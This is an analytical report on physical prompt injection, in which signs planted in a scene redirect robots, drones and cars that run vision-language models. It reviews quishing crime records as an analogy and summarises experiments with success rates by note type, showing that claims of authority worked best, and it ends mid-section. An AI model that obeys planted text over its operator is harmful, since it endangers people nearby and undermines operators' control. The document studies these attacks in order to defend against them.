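# Situational crime prevention and planted signs that mislead robots

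## Robots that read signs and the study of crime opportunities

Situational crime prevention is a branch of criminology that tries to reduce specific crimes by changing the settings in which they happen rather than the offenders. Most of its work concerns offences such as burglary, robbery and vandalism, but it can also be applied to attacks on machines that read text. Some robots, drones and cars now use AI models that process camera images, including any writing in them. Security researchers have shown that a person can redirect such a machine by placing text where its camera will see it, a technique they call physical prompt injection. The text, printed or displayed, is a planted sign, and planting it requires no access to the machine's software. Criminology offers ways to study who would do this, which changes to the machine or the place would stop them, and which would only send them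 to another target.

### From camera image to movement

Robots, drones and self-driving cars are examples of embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into layers. A perception layer turns input from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings. A reasoning layer combines that description with an instruction to produce a goal or a plan, and a control layer converts the plan into signals for the motors. Engineers wrote the reasoning layer of early robots by hand as fixed rules. Many recent robots instead use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and produces text that the robot can use as a plan.

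Google's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, describes a practical example, a VLM that Google offers to robot developers. The developer sends the model a camera image and a command in ordinary language. The model can return the coordinates of objects, or it can break the command into smaller tasks and call functions in the robot's own software. For example, it can turn a request to put an apple in a bowl into steps for locating, grasping and placing the apple.

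Engineers at Boston Dynamics connected an earlier version of this model to Spot, the company's four-legged robot. They gave the model a short list of tools: go to a location, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it, and put it down. Each call returned a result in words, such as that the gripper was already full, and the model used this to choose its next call. Spot's existing software handled the walking and the arm.

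Some models produce even more text between the camera input and the movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one that first writes out a series of short steps, such as moving the gripper closer to a pile of clothes, and then maps each step to a movement. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues call this intermediate text the "command layer". Anyone who can change this text can change what the robot does next.

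Writing in the scene can reach the command layer because of the way a VLM combines its inputs. Burbano and colleagues write the process as

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

where I is the camera image and p is the text prompt from the operator. The vision encoder f_v converts the image into numerical vectors, the tokenizer f_t converts the prompt into vectors in the same space, and the language model f_l combines the two and generates the output y. A sign in the scene comes in through f_v and the operator's command through f_t, so they do arrive by different routes. But nothing in the vectors that come from the image records who put up the sign, or whether that person had any right to direct the robot. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, describe this as a lack of provenance: a genuine warning and a planted one both reach the model as pixels.

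Text-only systems have the same weakness. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model is only meant to process, such as a web page. According to *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), these attacks succeed because language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. The paper adds that even when injected text changes a robot's plan, the new plan may not fit the robot's internal description of its surroundings, and the later stages may not be able to carry it out.

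Changing a robot's plan does not necessarily change its movement, and not all experiments test both. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) gave three VLMs a sorting command and overhead photographs of a table with baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables. Each model returned the item to pick, the basket to use and a list of steps, but no robot arm carried out the plan. Burbano and colleagues worked mostly with simulations and images, but they also changed the course of a small robotic car by placing printed signs in front of it.

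### What separates a planted sign from other deceptions

Samarakoon and colleagues describe physical prompt injection as "physical in delivery but linguistic in mechanism". Physical delivery excludes attacks that corrupt the task before it reaches the robot, for example through a compromised task queue. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) classes these as direct injection. The linguistic mechanism excludes a much older family of attacks on machine vision, in which researchers attach a pattern to an object so that a classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) assigns it the wrong label. The pattern means nothing to people, and the machine's error is about what the object is. Altered stop signs are the best-known example.

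A model may perceive everything correctly, including a planted sign, and still produce the wrong plan. Samarakoon and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning referred to the sign in 99.9% of successful attacks. They detected these references by searching for keywords, which is a rough method, but the figure is so high that the models are unlikely to have simply misread the scene. People nearby can also read a planted sign, whereas they cannot tell what an adversarial pattern is for.

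It is harder to distinguish giving an order from deceiving about a fact. Suppose someone puts up a notice that an open road is closed. A driver who believes this false statement takes a detour but still has the same destination. In physical prompt injection, text in the scene takes the place of the operator's command. The two can overlap in practice. Some of the notes in the experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues were labels rather than orders, and a robot that relies on a false label can end up with the same plan that an order would have produced. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A map or a second sensor can expose a false statement about a road, but an order is neither true nor false, so the only thing to check is whether its author had the authority to give it.

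A robot that ignored all writing would be simple to build but bad at many jobs. Chang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three road scenes in which the signs have the same words. The sign directs a vehicle around an obstruction in the first scene, is irrelevant to its route in the second, and directs it off a cliff in the third. A vehicle that ignores every sign fails in the first scene, while one that follows every sign fails in the other two. Chang and colleagues call this problem trust boundary confusion.

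Their formal definitions depend on a sign's consequences. A sign is helpful if the plan that takes it into account satisfies the safety constraints, even where this overrides the user. It is misleading if the resulting plan departs from the user's intent or breaks a safety constraint. Read literally, the two definitions overlap, since a genuine no-entry sign that stops a robot on an errand keeps the robot safe but also defeats the user's intent. The definitions are workable for scoring an experiment in which the researchers already know which signs are genuine, but a robot in a corridor does not have that information.

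### Which machines act on text in 2026

Road vehicles are the largest group of machines that respond to signs. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the cameras on the company's driverless cars read street signs, and the cars compare what they sense with detailed stored maps. The maps free computing power for whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. A vision-language model (VLM) gives the car what Waymo calls semantic "hints" in unusual situations, but it is too slow to control the car in real time. An earlier post, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane, where the VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to take another route. A separate onboard system then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

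These layers make it unlikely that a single piece of text could send a Waymo car into a wall. They offer less protection against a wrong turn that is legal and causes no collision, because it would pass the check. Neither post explains how the VLM treats writing that is not a traffic sign. Google states in *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) that the Gemini voice assistant in the cabin runs entirely independently of the driving system.

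Tesla's driver-assistance system relies more heavily on cameras. The owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, states that the feature depends on the cameras' ability to detect traffic lights, stop signs and road markings. The system sets the car's maximum speed partly from the speed limit it currently detects. A human driver must supervise throughout. Release notes from September 2026, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), mention "expanding traffic sign understanding" and list extending "reasoning" from destination handling to all driving behaviours as a future improvement. This widens the range of signs that can affect the car but does not amount to following arbitrary written instructions. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies developing single neural networks that go from raw sensor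 data to steering. Waymo objects that such designs lack sufficient guardrails.

The clearest case of a robot taking its task from writing in its surroundings is Boston Dynamics' Spot project. In a demonstration, the robot followed handwritten instructions on a whiteboard to tidy up shoes and cans in a house. The robot was meant to take commands from text in the scene, and nothing in the company's account suggests that the system checked who had written them. Boston Dynamics calls the project experimental and "not a hardened application". The robot also had a fixed list of tools, which limited what any instruction could achieve.

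Spot uses the same family of models differently in commercial inspections. Since April 2026, Boston Dynamics has offered customers of its inspection software a version that runs on Gemini models, and it lists gauge readings, digital displays and pallet counts among the software's tasks. The robot reads a display much as a meter reader would and treats the number as inspection data. A false display could corrupt the inspection result, but the company describes no function by which the text would redirect the robot.

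More general systems are becoming available. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released its current reasoning model for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to developers, but gave the companion models that generate movement directly only to early-access partners. Anyone who builds a robot on the reasoning model decides how strongly text in the scene can influence the robot, so it is hard to judge a robot's exposure from the model's name alone. Even less is known about drones. Burbano and colleagues describe research systems that use VLMs to find a landing site or track an object from a verbal description, but these are prototypes rather than products with a known number of users.

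According to their developers, many machines in service respond to a restricted set of signs, some read text as data, and very few take open-ended instructions from their surroundings. Laboratory attacks mostly concern the last kind. The success rate of these attacks does not measure how many such machines are in use in warehouses and streets.

### Situational crime prevention

The criminologist Ronald Clarke wrote the standard statement of the approach, *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997), and traces its origins to the research department of the British Home Office in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers there were studying the treatment of young offenders, with discouraging results, but they noticed that whether a boy ran away from a training school or hostel seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. This suggested that the setting might also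 influence behaviour outside institutions.

Clarke defines situational crime prevention as measures that address a highly specific form of crime, change the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and "make crime more difficult and risky, or less rewarding and excusable" in the eyes of a wide range of offenders.

Clarke illustrates the need for specificity with a study by Poyner and Webb of burglary in one British city. Burglars who wanted cash or jewellery worked mostly on foot in older houses near the centre. Those who wanted televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs, because they needed a car nearby to carry the goods. Better security at the point of entry suited the inner city, while the suburbs needed a clearer view of parking places. Clarke was not writing about robots, but by the same reasoning, a sign that misdirects a delivery robot and a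 sign that makes a warehouse robot missort stock may be two different crimes with different remedies.

One of the two theories that support the approach is the rational choice perspective, which Clarke developed with Derek Cornish. It treats offenders as people who weigh effort, risk and reward, however hastily or badly. Clarke answers the objection that much crime is impulsive or angry by arguing that even determined or emotional offenders take some account of how risky and difficult a situation is. He also includes moral reluctance in the calculation, since many people would take small items from an employer but few would rob an old woman in the street. This matters for planted signs because a prankster and an extortionist would presumably make very different calculations.

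The other theory is the routine activity approach of Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson. As the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) summarises it, a crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. A guardian is a person or device whose presence makes an offence more likely to be noticed or stopped, so a lock or alarm can count as well as a security guard. If the theory is applied to planted signs, which is again an inference, the target is a robot whose model acts on text in view. The guardian could be an employee who walks past and reads the sign, or software that rejects the resulting plan. A robot working alone at night with neither would be a suitable target without a guardian, so a crime would require only a motivated offender.

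Cornish and Clarke sorted the practical measures into 25 techniques in five groups. The examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

| Family | What the measure changes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | The crime becomes harder to carry out | Steering column locks |
| Increase the risks | Someone is more likely to notice the offender | Improved street lighting |
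| Reduce the rewards | The offender gains less | Ink tags on shop merchandise |
| Reduce provocations | Fewer frustrations and pressures push people towards offending | Efficient queues and polite service |
| Remove excuses | Compliance is easier and a breach harder to justify | Litter bins |

Target hardening, which means making a target physically or technically harder to attack, is only one of the 25 techniques of situational crime prevention, although computer security researchers turn to it most readily. Another technique, in the family that removes excuses, is to post instructions such as "No Parking" and "Private Property". Place managers (whoever is responsible for a site, such as a council, shop or warehouse operator) who cleared a site of text to protect its robots would lose some of the signs they use to prevent crime.

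A crime script lists the steps an offender must complete, from preparation to exit, and each step is a point at which a measure might interrupt the crime. Displacement occurs when a blocked offence reappears at another place or time, against another target, by another method or as another crime. Clarke reports that research has generally found rather little displacement, although critics long assumed it would cancel most of the gains from prevention. Other critics object that the approach treats symptoms and ignores causes such as unemployment and poor housing. This objection is weaker when the aim is to protect a particular type of machine, because nobody expects such a measure to lower crime in general.

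One case study in Clarke's collection covers the introduction of Caller-ID in New Jersey, which threatened callers' anonymity and seems to have substantially reduced obscene telephone calls. The parallel with planted signs is loose but suggestive, since a sign, like a telephone call before Caller-ID, gives no indication of who it came from.

Criminologists have since applied the approach more widely in computing. Ho and colleagues (2024) linked situational prevention of cybercrime to the security controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard for information security. *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention* (Johnson, 2024) argues that universities, police and governments have tended to react to new offences after they appear. It discusses how to anticipate them, and its examples include crimes involving AI. Johnson notes that online fraud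 and related offences now account for as many crimes in the UK as the traditional kinds, which gives some idea of how much crime a late response can allow.

No published study appears to apply situational crime prevention to planted signs. The security experiments test whether a sign can change a robot's plan, but the researchers plant the signs themselves, so the results contain no information about offenders' motives, opportunities or fear of being caught. Crime research covers those matters, but for human victims and ordinary property. Any claim about which measures would deter people from planting such signs therefore rests on analogy with other crimes.

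## Fake QR codes and false signs: what the records show

In crime records, the closest match to signs planted to mislead robots is signs that criminals put up to mislead people. Many of these cases involve quishing, fraud that uses a QR code to lead a victim to a false website. A QR code is a grid of black and white squares that a phone camera converts into a web address. In car parks, an offender sticks a code on a ticket machine or a nearby board, and a driver who scans it reaches a page that imitates the operator's payment site. The page collects card details, which the offender uses to take money. The driver may also get a penalty charge because the real parking fee is still unpaid. People cannot read the code, so they have to judge it by the machine it is stuck to and the words around it.

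### The British counts

The longest run of figures comes from Action Fraud, which was the national centre for reporting fraud until late 2025. According to the BBC's *QR code 'quishing' scams up 14-fold in five years*, the centre received 100 reports of QR code scams in 2019 and 1,386 in 2024. Reports over the whole period totalled almost 3,000, a fifth of them from the Metropolitan Police area. Morris (2025), in *QR code car park scams becoming rising problem in the North East*, gives a figure of 653 for 2023, so reports more than doubled the following year. More offending may not explain all of that rise. Car parks were moving to cashless payment, and more victims may have recognised the fraud as councils and newspapers began to warn about it.

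Action Fraud's *New quishing alert* (2025) gives a much lower figure of 784 reports between April 2024 and April 2025, with almost £3.5 million lost. The dates alone cannot plausibly explain the gap, because the two periods share about nine months. Even if all 784 reports had arrived before the end of 2024, there would have to have been another 602 in the first three months of that year to reach 1,386, and there were only 653 in the whole of 2023. The two counts probably used different definitions. Morris describes the larger one as reports "linked to QR codes", which might include any report that mentions a code, whereas the alert counts reports of quishing. This is an inference, since neither publication explains how staff selected the reports.

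Both counts include more than stickers. Ramsey states in *Scam alert* that the 1,386 reports cover all QR code scams, not just those involving parking. Action Fraud's alert names car parks as the most frequent setting, but it also describes online sellers who received codes by email and messages that impersonated HMRC, the British tax authority. Codes also arrive by post. Friends Against Scams, a consumer campaign, describes a letter to a Kent resident that claimed to come from the energy regulator and had a code on the back for paying a bogus debt. In March 2026, West Mercia Police (2026) said that most reported QR scams still occurred in open spaces such as stations and car parks, but warned of growing numbers in emails. Emailed codes have little in common with planted signs, because nobody has to visit a site to place them and no attendant can remove them.

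A narrower count, from a freedom of information request by the company Ailsa Reliability Solutions, covers only car parks. Honest John's *The QR code trap* (2026) lists nine reported cases in 2022, which cost drivers £322 in total, and 133 in 2025, which cost them £29,682. The RAC's *QR parking scams soar in number across the UK* puts the total loss since 2022 at £56,000 or more. The data include only fraud that victims reported to the police, as the money-saving site Be Clever With Your Cash points out.

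| Count | Period | What it covers | Reports | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fraud data obtained by the BBC | 2024 | All QR code scams | 1,386 | Not given |
| Alert by Action Fraud | April 2024 to April 2025 | Quishing, including emailed codes | 784 | Almost £3.5 million |
| Request data published by Honest John | 2025 | Fake codes in car parks | 133 | £29,682 |

The average loss is about £4,500 per report in Action Fraud's alert and about £220 in the car park data. Emailed codes may account for part of this difference, and further fraud after the first payment may account for another part. Katherine Hart of the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, the professional body for trading standards officers, told the BBC that victims often lose a small sum at first while the offenders gather data. Days or weeks later, someone claiming to be from the bank or the police phones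 and uses those details to try to take everything. A 71-year-old woman who scanned a code at Thornaby station in north-east England lost £13,000. According to Lunn's *Beware the QR code*, the offenders impersonated her bank, set up online banking in her name and took out a £7,500 loan. Such a case could add a few pounds or many thousands to the statistics, depending on when the victim reports it and which losses they connect with the code.

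Figures for 2026 are scarce. Action Fraud closed in December 2025 and a new service replaced it, as Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* notes, so later totals may not be comparable with earlier ones. The new service's first annual assessment covers the financial year 2025/26. Its official summary, Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*, gives figures for fraud that used AI but none for QR codes. The fraud has continued. In July 2026 West Berkshire Council found fake codes on some of its parking machines, as Eichler (2026) reported in *Council warns of fake QR code stickers on parking machines*.

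### What the councils found

Police counts depend on victims coming forward. For *'Quishing'*, reporters at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, instead asked the organisations that run the car parks, sending freedom of information requests to every council and hospital trust in the UK. Of the 373 local authorities that replied, 123 had received reports of fake QR codes in their car parks during the previous year. Sheffield's council reported that scammers had targeted all 370 of its ticket machines. Several other councils, including Bradford, Cheltenham and Sandwell, each had more than a dozen affected car parks. The reporters obtained the names of about 400 affected car parks and found that scammers had also targeted more than 20 hospitals.

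Sheffield's 370 machines outnumber the 133 car park cases that victims in the whole country reported in 2025. Councils count machines or sites, while the police count people who complain. Several drivers may fall for one sticker, or an attendant may remove it before anyone does. The councils' answers are therefore better evidence of how often people plant false codes, and the police data are better evidence of the harm. TBIJ does not report whether offenders covered Sheffield all at once or over many months. Either way, so many machines in one city suggests that putting up a sticker takes little effort and that offenders see little risk in it.

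The private operator National Car Parks, by contrast, told the BBC that scammers had targeted only two of its 800 car parks. The company inspected its signs and checked its codes every day, but its sites also differed from the councils' in other ways, so the figures don't show how much effect the checks had.

Removing fake codes did not always end the problem. On 17 September 2024 Leicester City Council announced that staff were removing fake codes that had appeared on parking machines in the city centre over the previous few days. Its notice, *Fraudsters target council parking machines with fake QR codes* (2024), also stated that the council no longer used QR codes at its car parks. Less than a month later the council reported more stickers, in the centre and in the Westcotes area. The codes were different from the first set, and the offenders had often stuck several on the same machine.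 The council did not publicly establish whether the same people had returned.

Sunderland's council removed 27 fake codes from six sites in late 2025, according to Local Transport Today's *Sunderland issues warning over fake parking QR codes* (2025). Like Leicester and West Berkshire, Sunderland did not use QR codes for parking. A fake code therefore needs only to look plausible on a parking machine, even where there is no genuine code to copy or cover. A driver who has used codes elsewhere has little reason to know that the local council does not use them.

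These notices rarely record how long a sticker stayed up, because staff usually know when they found it but not when it appeared. One account in the BBC's article indicates how quickly a sticker can reach victims. Joe Hall's girlfriend scanned a false code in Luton, and four people behind her did the same. The next day £400 disappeared from her bank account, although she later got it back. Hall returned to the car park and found that the code was a sticker in the same font and colours as the real signs. If five people can scan a code within minutes, even a daily inspection would leave time for many victims.

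### From a sticker in Leamington Spa to a company in Dubai

TBIJ traced one scam from Leamington Spa, a town in the English Midlands, to a network of companies abroad. Comsure, a compliance consultancy, summarises the investigation in *DUBAI-CYPRUS-UK-BELGIUM and a listed company* (2025). The reporters began with the website that had tried to take the victim's money and found it in data about the high-risk clients of Worldline, a large payment processor. The data listed the site under Aether Group, a Dubai business that described itself as a marketing consultancy and had more than 1,000 websites and 300 companies on Worldline's books.

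Hundreds of letterbox companies in the UK and Cyprus owned the websites, and their listed directors appeared to be nominees. Worldline handled nearly £50 million for Aether in one year, and internal reports indicated that managers had overruled a risk team that wanted to reduce fraud. The man TBIJ named as the group's head categorically denied any unlawful or fraudulent conduct.

Arrests followed in November 2025. According to TBIJ's *Police arrest 18 in anti-fraud operation linked to ‘quishing’ scam* (2025), German prosecutors announced that they had dismantled three fraud and money-laundering networks, and police agencies confirmed that Aether was among the groups under investigation. Officers in nine countries took part and searched 60 addresses. Investigators allege that the networks misused the card data of about 4.3 million people to process nearly 20 million fake online subscriptions.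 Kirui (2025) reports in *Cyprus Shell Firms Helped Power a €300M Global Credit Card Scam* that the recurring charges were kept small, usually under €50, to avoid detection. Milton Haworth, a British victim, was charged a similar amount. He scanned a code in a council car park in Castleford, agreed to a 90p fee to verify his bank details and found the next day that he had paid £39 for a subscription.

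The criminal case does not prove that the arrested people planted signs. It concerns subscriptions sold between 2016 and 2021, before most of the reports about car parks, and TBIJ attributes only some of the British codes to Aether. The published accounts do not identify who put up the sticker in Leamington Spa. Hart told the BBC that some people who place the codes are probably at the bottom of a criminal hierarchy and may not be aware of the implications. If so, the police could catch a person at a ticket machine without affecting the websites and payment accounts that make the fraud profitable, and the organisers could recruit someone else to place the stickers.

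### The Manhattan parking meters

Prosecutors in New York describe a much smaller operation. Lane (2026) recounts one driver's experience in *Fake QR codes on Manhattan parking meters lead to identity theft charges*. In June 2025 the driver scanned a code on a parking meter on East 10th Street in Manhattan. It opened a website with the logo of ParkNYC, the city's official parking service, and a form for a card number, expiry date, phone number, billing address and number plate. He tried several times to submit the details, but the page kept buffering. He looked at the meter again and saw that the code was a sticker on top of the official ParkNYC sticker. He alerted his banks before he lost any money and reported the sticker.

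The city's Department of Transportation then inspected meters throughout Manhattan and removed 64 fake codes. It warned drivers that same month, after a visitor wrote on Reddit that he had entered his card details on a fake site. The city does not ask drivers to scan a code when they park, so any such request on a meter was false. However, the driver on East 10th Street noticed the sticker only after the website failed. If the page had accepted his details the first time, he might not have looked at the meter again. The public accounts do not include the date the stickers went up, so nobody can calculate how long the codes were in use before the inspection.

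Prosecutors say that investigators from the city's Department of Investigation traced the website's account to a 39-year-old man from Brooklyn, and that he had also bought two packs of shipping labels that could serve as stickers. On 30 September 2026, about 15 months after the driver's report, the Manhattan District Attorney announced the man's arrest and indictment. The indictment has five counts of second-degree identity theft, a felony, and six counts of criminal impersonation, a misdemeanour.

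He pleaded not guilty to all of them. The court released him on non-monetary conditions, and his next hearing is due on 15 December 2026 (Valenti, 2026, *NYC parking scam*). His lawyer declined to comment because he had only just received the prosecution's evidence.

Prosecutors have not said how many people entered their details or whether anyone lost money, and the investigation continues. The evidence they have made public concerns an online account and a purchase of labels. Neither news report mentions a witness or a camera that recorded anyone at a meter, so apparently nobody reported seeing any of the 64 stickers put up, even though they were on public streets in one of the busiest places in the United States. The trial may bring out more evidence.

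### Christchurch, Wellington and Auckland in 2026

In New Zealand, fake codes appeared in three cities within eight weeks. Christchurch City Council found the first on the morning of 14 July 2026, on its own machines and those of other parking providers. In each case someone had also defaced the machine's screen with permanent marker, as Lynch (2026) describes in *Christchurch motorists warned after scammers plant fake payment QR codes*. The council believed the damage was meant to stop customers from using the machine and push them towards the sticker. Drivers no longer had a working alternative to the false sign, which looked like the only way to pay to anyone in a hurry.

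Wellington's council staff removed about a dozen stickers over a couple of days in early September. On 8 September Auckland Transport, which manages the city's parking, warned that staff had found "a handful" on meters in the city centre. These details come from News Wire's *Fake QR code stickers turn up on Auckland parking meters* (2026), an AI-written article that quotes statements from Auckland Transport and the police. A detective in Auckland's financial crime unit thought it highly likely that an offshore scam centre ran the websites. No authority has published evidence that one group was responsible in all three cities, and the order of events alone does not show whether offenders moved on because Christchurch had increased its checks.

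Auckland Transport told drivers to ignore every QR code on its machines, because it uses none. This rule works only for public machines. Wilson Parking, a private operator, has a genuine payment service that gives each participating car park its own QR code. A driver who goes from a public street to a private car park may not know who owns the machine, and so may not know whether the rule applies.

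Police in New Westminster, Canada, received numerous reports of a similar scam in August 2026, and one victim lost $2,000 (Petrarca, 2026, *New Westminster Police Warn of Parking Meter QR Code Scam Targeting Drivers*). Officers were removing the stickers and investigating where they came from.

### False parking notices and road signs

*Parking scams* (Richards, 2025) describes fake parking charge notices that offenders leave under windscreen wipers in the UK. The notices copy official logos and give the car's correct registration number and the name of a real car park. Richards says the problem is rising, though he works for a parking services company, which has an interest in public trust in genuine notices. Each notice takes more work than a sticker because the offender has to prepare it for a particular car. But it reaches a driver who already fears a penalty, and it leaves nothing on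 a machine for an attendant to find.

Money is not always the motive for false road signs. In 2001 the artist Richard Ankrom added a route marker to an overhead motorway sign in Los Angeles because he thought the official sign failed to direct drivers to a major junction. His addition looked official and was accurate, and the state's transport department left it in place for about eight years. In January 2009 someone changed electronic message boards at roadworks in Austin, Texas, to warn drivers about zombies, evidently as a joke. These two famous incidents do not show how often people tamper with road signs.

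Ankrom put up his marker without authorisation, but its content was true, so it would have passed a check for accuracy. The zombie warning was so absurd that few drivers can have believed it. In both cases, the tampering could achieve its aim without confusing drivers or causing financial loss, so fraud statistics would include neither.

### Missing victims, stickers and offenders

Many victims never report a fraud, and small losses are the most likely to go unrecorded. Hart gave the BBC the example of someone who loses £2.99 and does not think it worth reporting, unaware that a criminal organisation now has their details. Naomi Grossman, a compliance manager at the software company VinciWorks, told Lunn that most victims do not realise a QR code was the cause until they see unexpected charges or receive a parking fine. By then it may be hard to trace the loss to a particular machine and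 day.

Some of the QR fraud that victims report can't be found in police databases. When someone asked Cleveland Police for its records of QR fraud since 2022, the force replied that it held none and suggested that Action Fraud might. Action Fraud directed people in Scotland to Police Scotland, which refused a similar request because its systems had no keyword search and staff would have had to read every theft report.

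South Yorkshire Police, whose area includes Sheffield, searched its crime records from January 2022 to July 2024. It found five entries that mentioned "QR" and judged one to be related to QR fraud. In that case, a stranger had collected a parcel from a supermarket before the customer arrived, and the force had identified no suspect. The search period ended before most of the year covered by TBIJ's requests, so the results do not contradict Sheffield's figure of 370 machines. However, a researcher would learn little about car parks from that database.

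TBIJ found that council staff often remove fake codes without recording the location. Moray Council's *FOI Request* (2025) shows that the Scottish council does not record how many reports it receives or which car parks are affected, although its attendants routinely check the machines and remove any offending stickers. A council with diligent attendants and no log can therefore report fewer incidents than one that records everything, so comparing the two may reveal more about their record-keeping than about crime. The lack of removal dates is also a serious loss for research into how long false signs last, because those dates would be the easiest part of the answer to collect.

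The records are weakest on offenders. Most council and police notices describe stickers and websites but no suspect. Haworth blamed the authorities for not pursuing people who take small amounts, and Joe Powell, a Labour MP, told TBIJ that fraud makes up 40% of crime in the UK but receives 1% of policing resources. The cases that led to named suspects or companies relied on a website account in Manhattan and payment data in Europe. Known offenders are therefore likely to be those who needed to collect money, since people who plant a false sign as a joke, out of spite or to cause disruption leave no such trail. A sign meant only to redirect a robot would not need a payment page either.

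## How often a planted sign works on a robot

Crime records show that false signs can deceive people, but only experiments can show whether they work on robots. Published attack success rates (the share of trials in which the robot or model does what the attacker intended) range from zero to 100%. They vary so much because researchers tested different models, assumed attackers had different advantages and defined success differently. The models had no added defences, and adding them can lower the rates considerably.

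### Paper notes on a sorting table

The most systematic evidence on simple printed notes comes from the sorting experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues, in which models planned where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit. The researchers wrote 20 attack notes and one harmless note, and photographed each in three table arrangements. They combined every photograph with three versions of the operator's command and ran each combination ten times on three models, for 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded if the model chose the item and basket that the note was meant to produce.

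The notes succeeded in 27.0% of attack trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never had this effect, so the presence of writing alone did not cause it. Success depended heavily on the type of note. The ranges below cover the three versions of the command.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
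| Replacement sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| Claim of authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |

Some notes nearly always worked on a particular model and others never did, so the overall rate of 27% does not show how often any given note works. One note succeeded in 86% of trials on GPT-4o and 68% on Gemini but only 2% on Qwen. A different selection of notes would have produced different averages. Each model faced 180 distinct attack situations, each repeated ten times with the same photograph and command, so the 1,800 trials provide less information than 1,800 different situations would.

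The success rate also depended on the operator's command. Replacement rules worked only when the command stated a sorting rule, apparently because the note then had a rule to replace. Across all the notes, the success rate on Gemini was 41.2% with this command and 21.3% with the simplest one. A more detailed command may make a robot easier to redirect, although the effect was much smaller on Qwen.

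The models' reasoning mentioned the note in almost every successful attack, but Qwen's reasoning usually didn't mention it when an attack failed. Samarakoon and colleagues therefore attribute the low success rate of attacks on Qwen mainly to inattention. They also state that Qwen always complied when it mentioned a note, but by their own figures it explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and complied in about 90. Inattention may therefore explain less of Qwen's resistance than they suggest, although these counts come from the same rough keyword search.

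### Signs tested before the attack

Burbano and colleagues assumed a better-informed attacker, who cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software but can place a sign in view of its camera. The attacker knows the robot's task and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The attacker can also query the same model in advance and has images of the general scene, though not the exact image the robot will capture. The attacker can therefore discard signs that fail and improve those that work before approaching the robot.

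The attack, called CHAI, reached success rates of up to 95.5% on a drone system that tracks a vehicle, 81.8% on a driving system and 72.8% on a drone choosing an emergency landing site. However, the highest rate in the detailed results for the tracking task is 92.5%, and Burbano and colleagues give an overall maximum of 92% in their conference slides. The researchers added the signs to the images digitally in all three tasks.

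They then tested the signs on images they had not used to develop them. They also counted how often each model gave the attacker's preferred answer with no sign present, since a model can make the same mistake without one. The table shows these results and those for a small real vehicle.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
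| Drone tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small real vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% and 92.5% | 17.4% | 54.3% and 42.1% |

The signs had a large effect on GPT-4o. InternVL, a smaller open-weight model, made many of the errors even with no sign present. In the driving task, the sign raised InternVL's error rate by only about 18 percentage points, so the 51.3% success rate, taken alone, overstates what the attacker achieved.

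In the real-vehicle test, the researchers printed the signs and placed a small robotic car in front of an obstacle, where the correct command was to stop. The two figures for each model come from two positions of the sign. Both count the model's commands in response to photographs taken by the car's camera under varied lighting, so they are not collision rates. In one example, GPT-4o's written reasoning included the possibility that the car could hit something, but its command was still to go forward.

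In another version of the landing task, the drone's decisions controlled its flight in a simulator. It always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but with a planted sign it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle changed as it flew. Movement alone does not necessarily stop a sign from working, at least when the attacker has been able to prepare for the scene.

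*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack without two of these advantages. The attacker cannot query the target system and does not know what its user has asked it to do, so the researchers used other models to choose a sign in advance. They report success rates between 80% and 98% for six models on a real ground vehicle with a camera.

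They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained a particular target word, so an answer that quoted the sign in order to reject it could have counted as a success. In simulation, the same method succeeded in only 16–35% of trials on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in more than 70% on most of the other models. The attack clearly could work even though the attacker lacked access, but the rates are not directly comparable with those for the sorting task, where the model had to choose a specific item and basket.

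### From a changed plan to a changed action

Most of these results record only what a model wrote. The August 2026 study *When Prompts Control Robots* also tracked what up to three simulated robots did as GPT-4o-mini controlled them in kitchen tasks. The researchers put the text straight into the model's list of observations, as if a camera had read it perfectly, rather than having the robots read signs.

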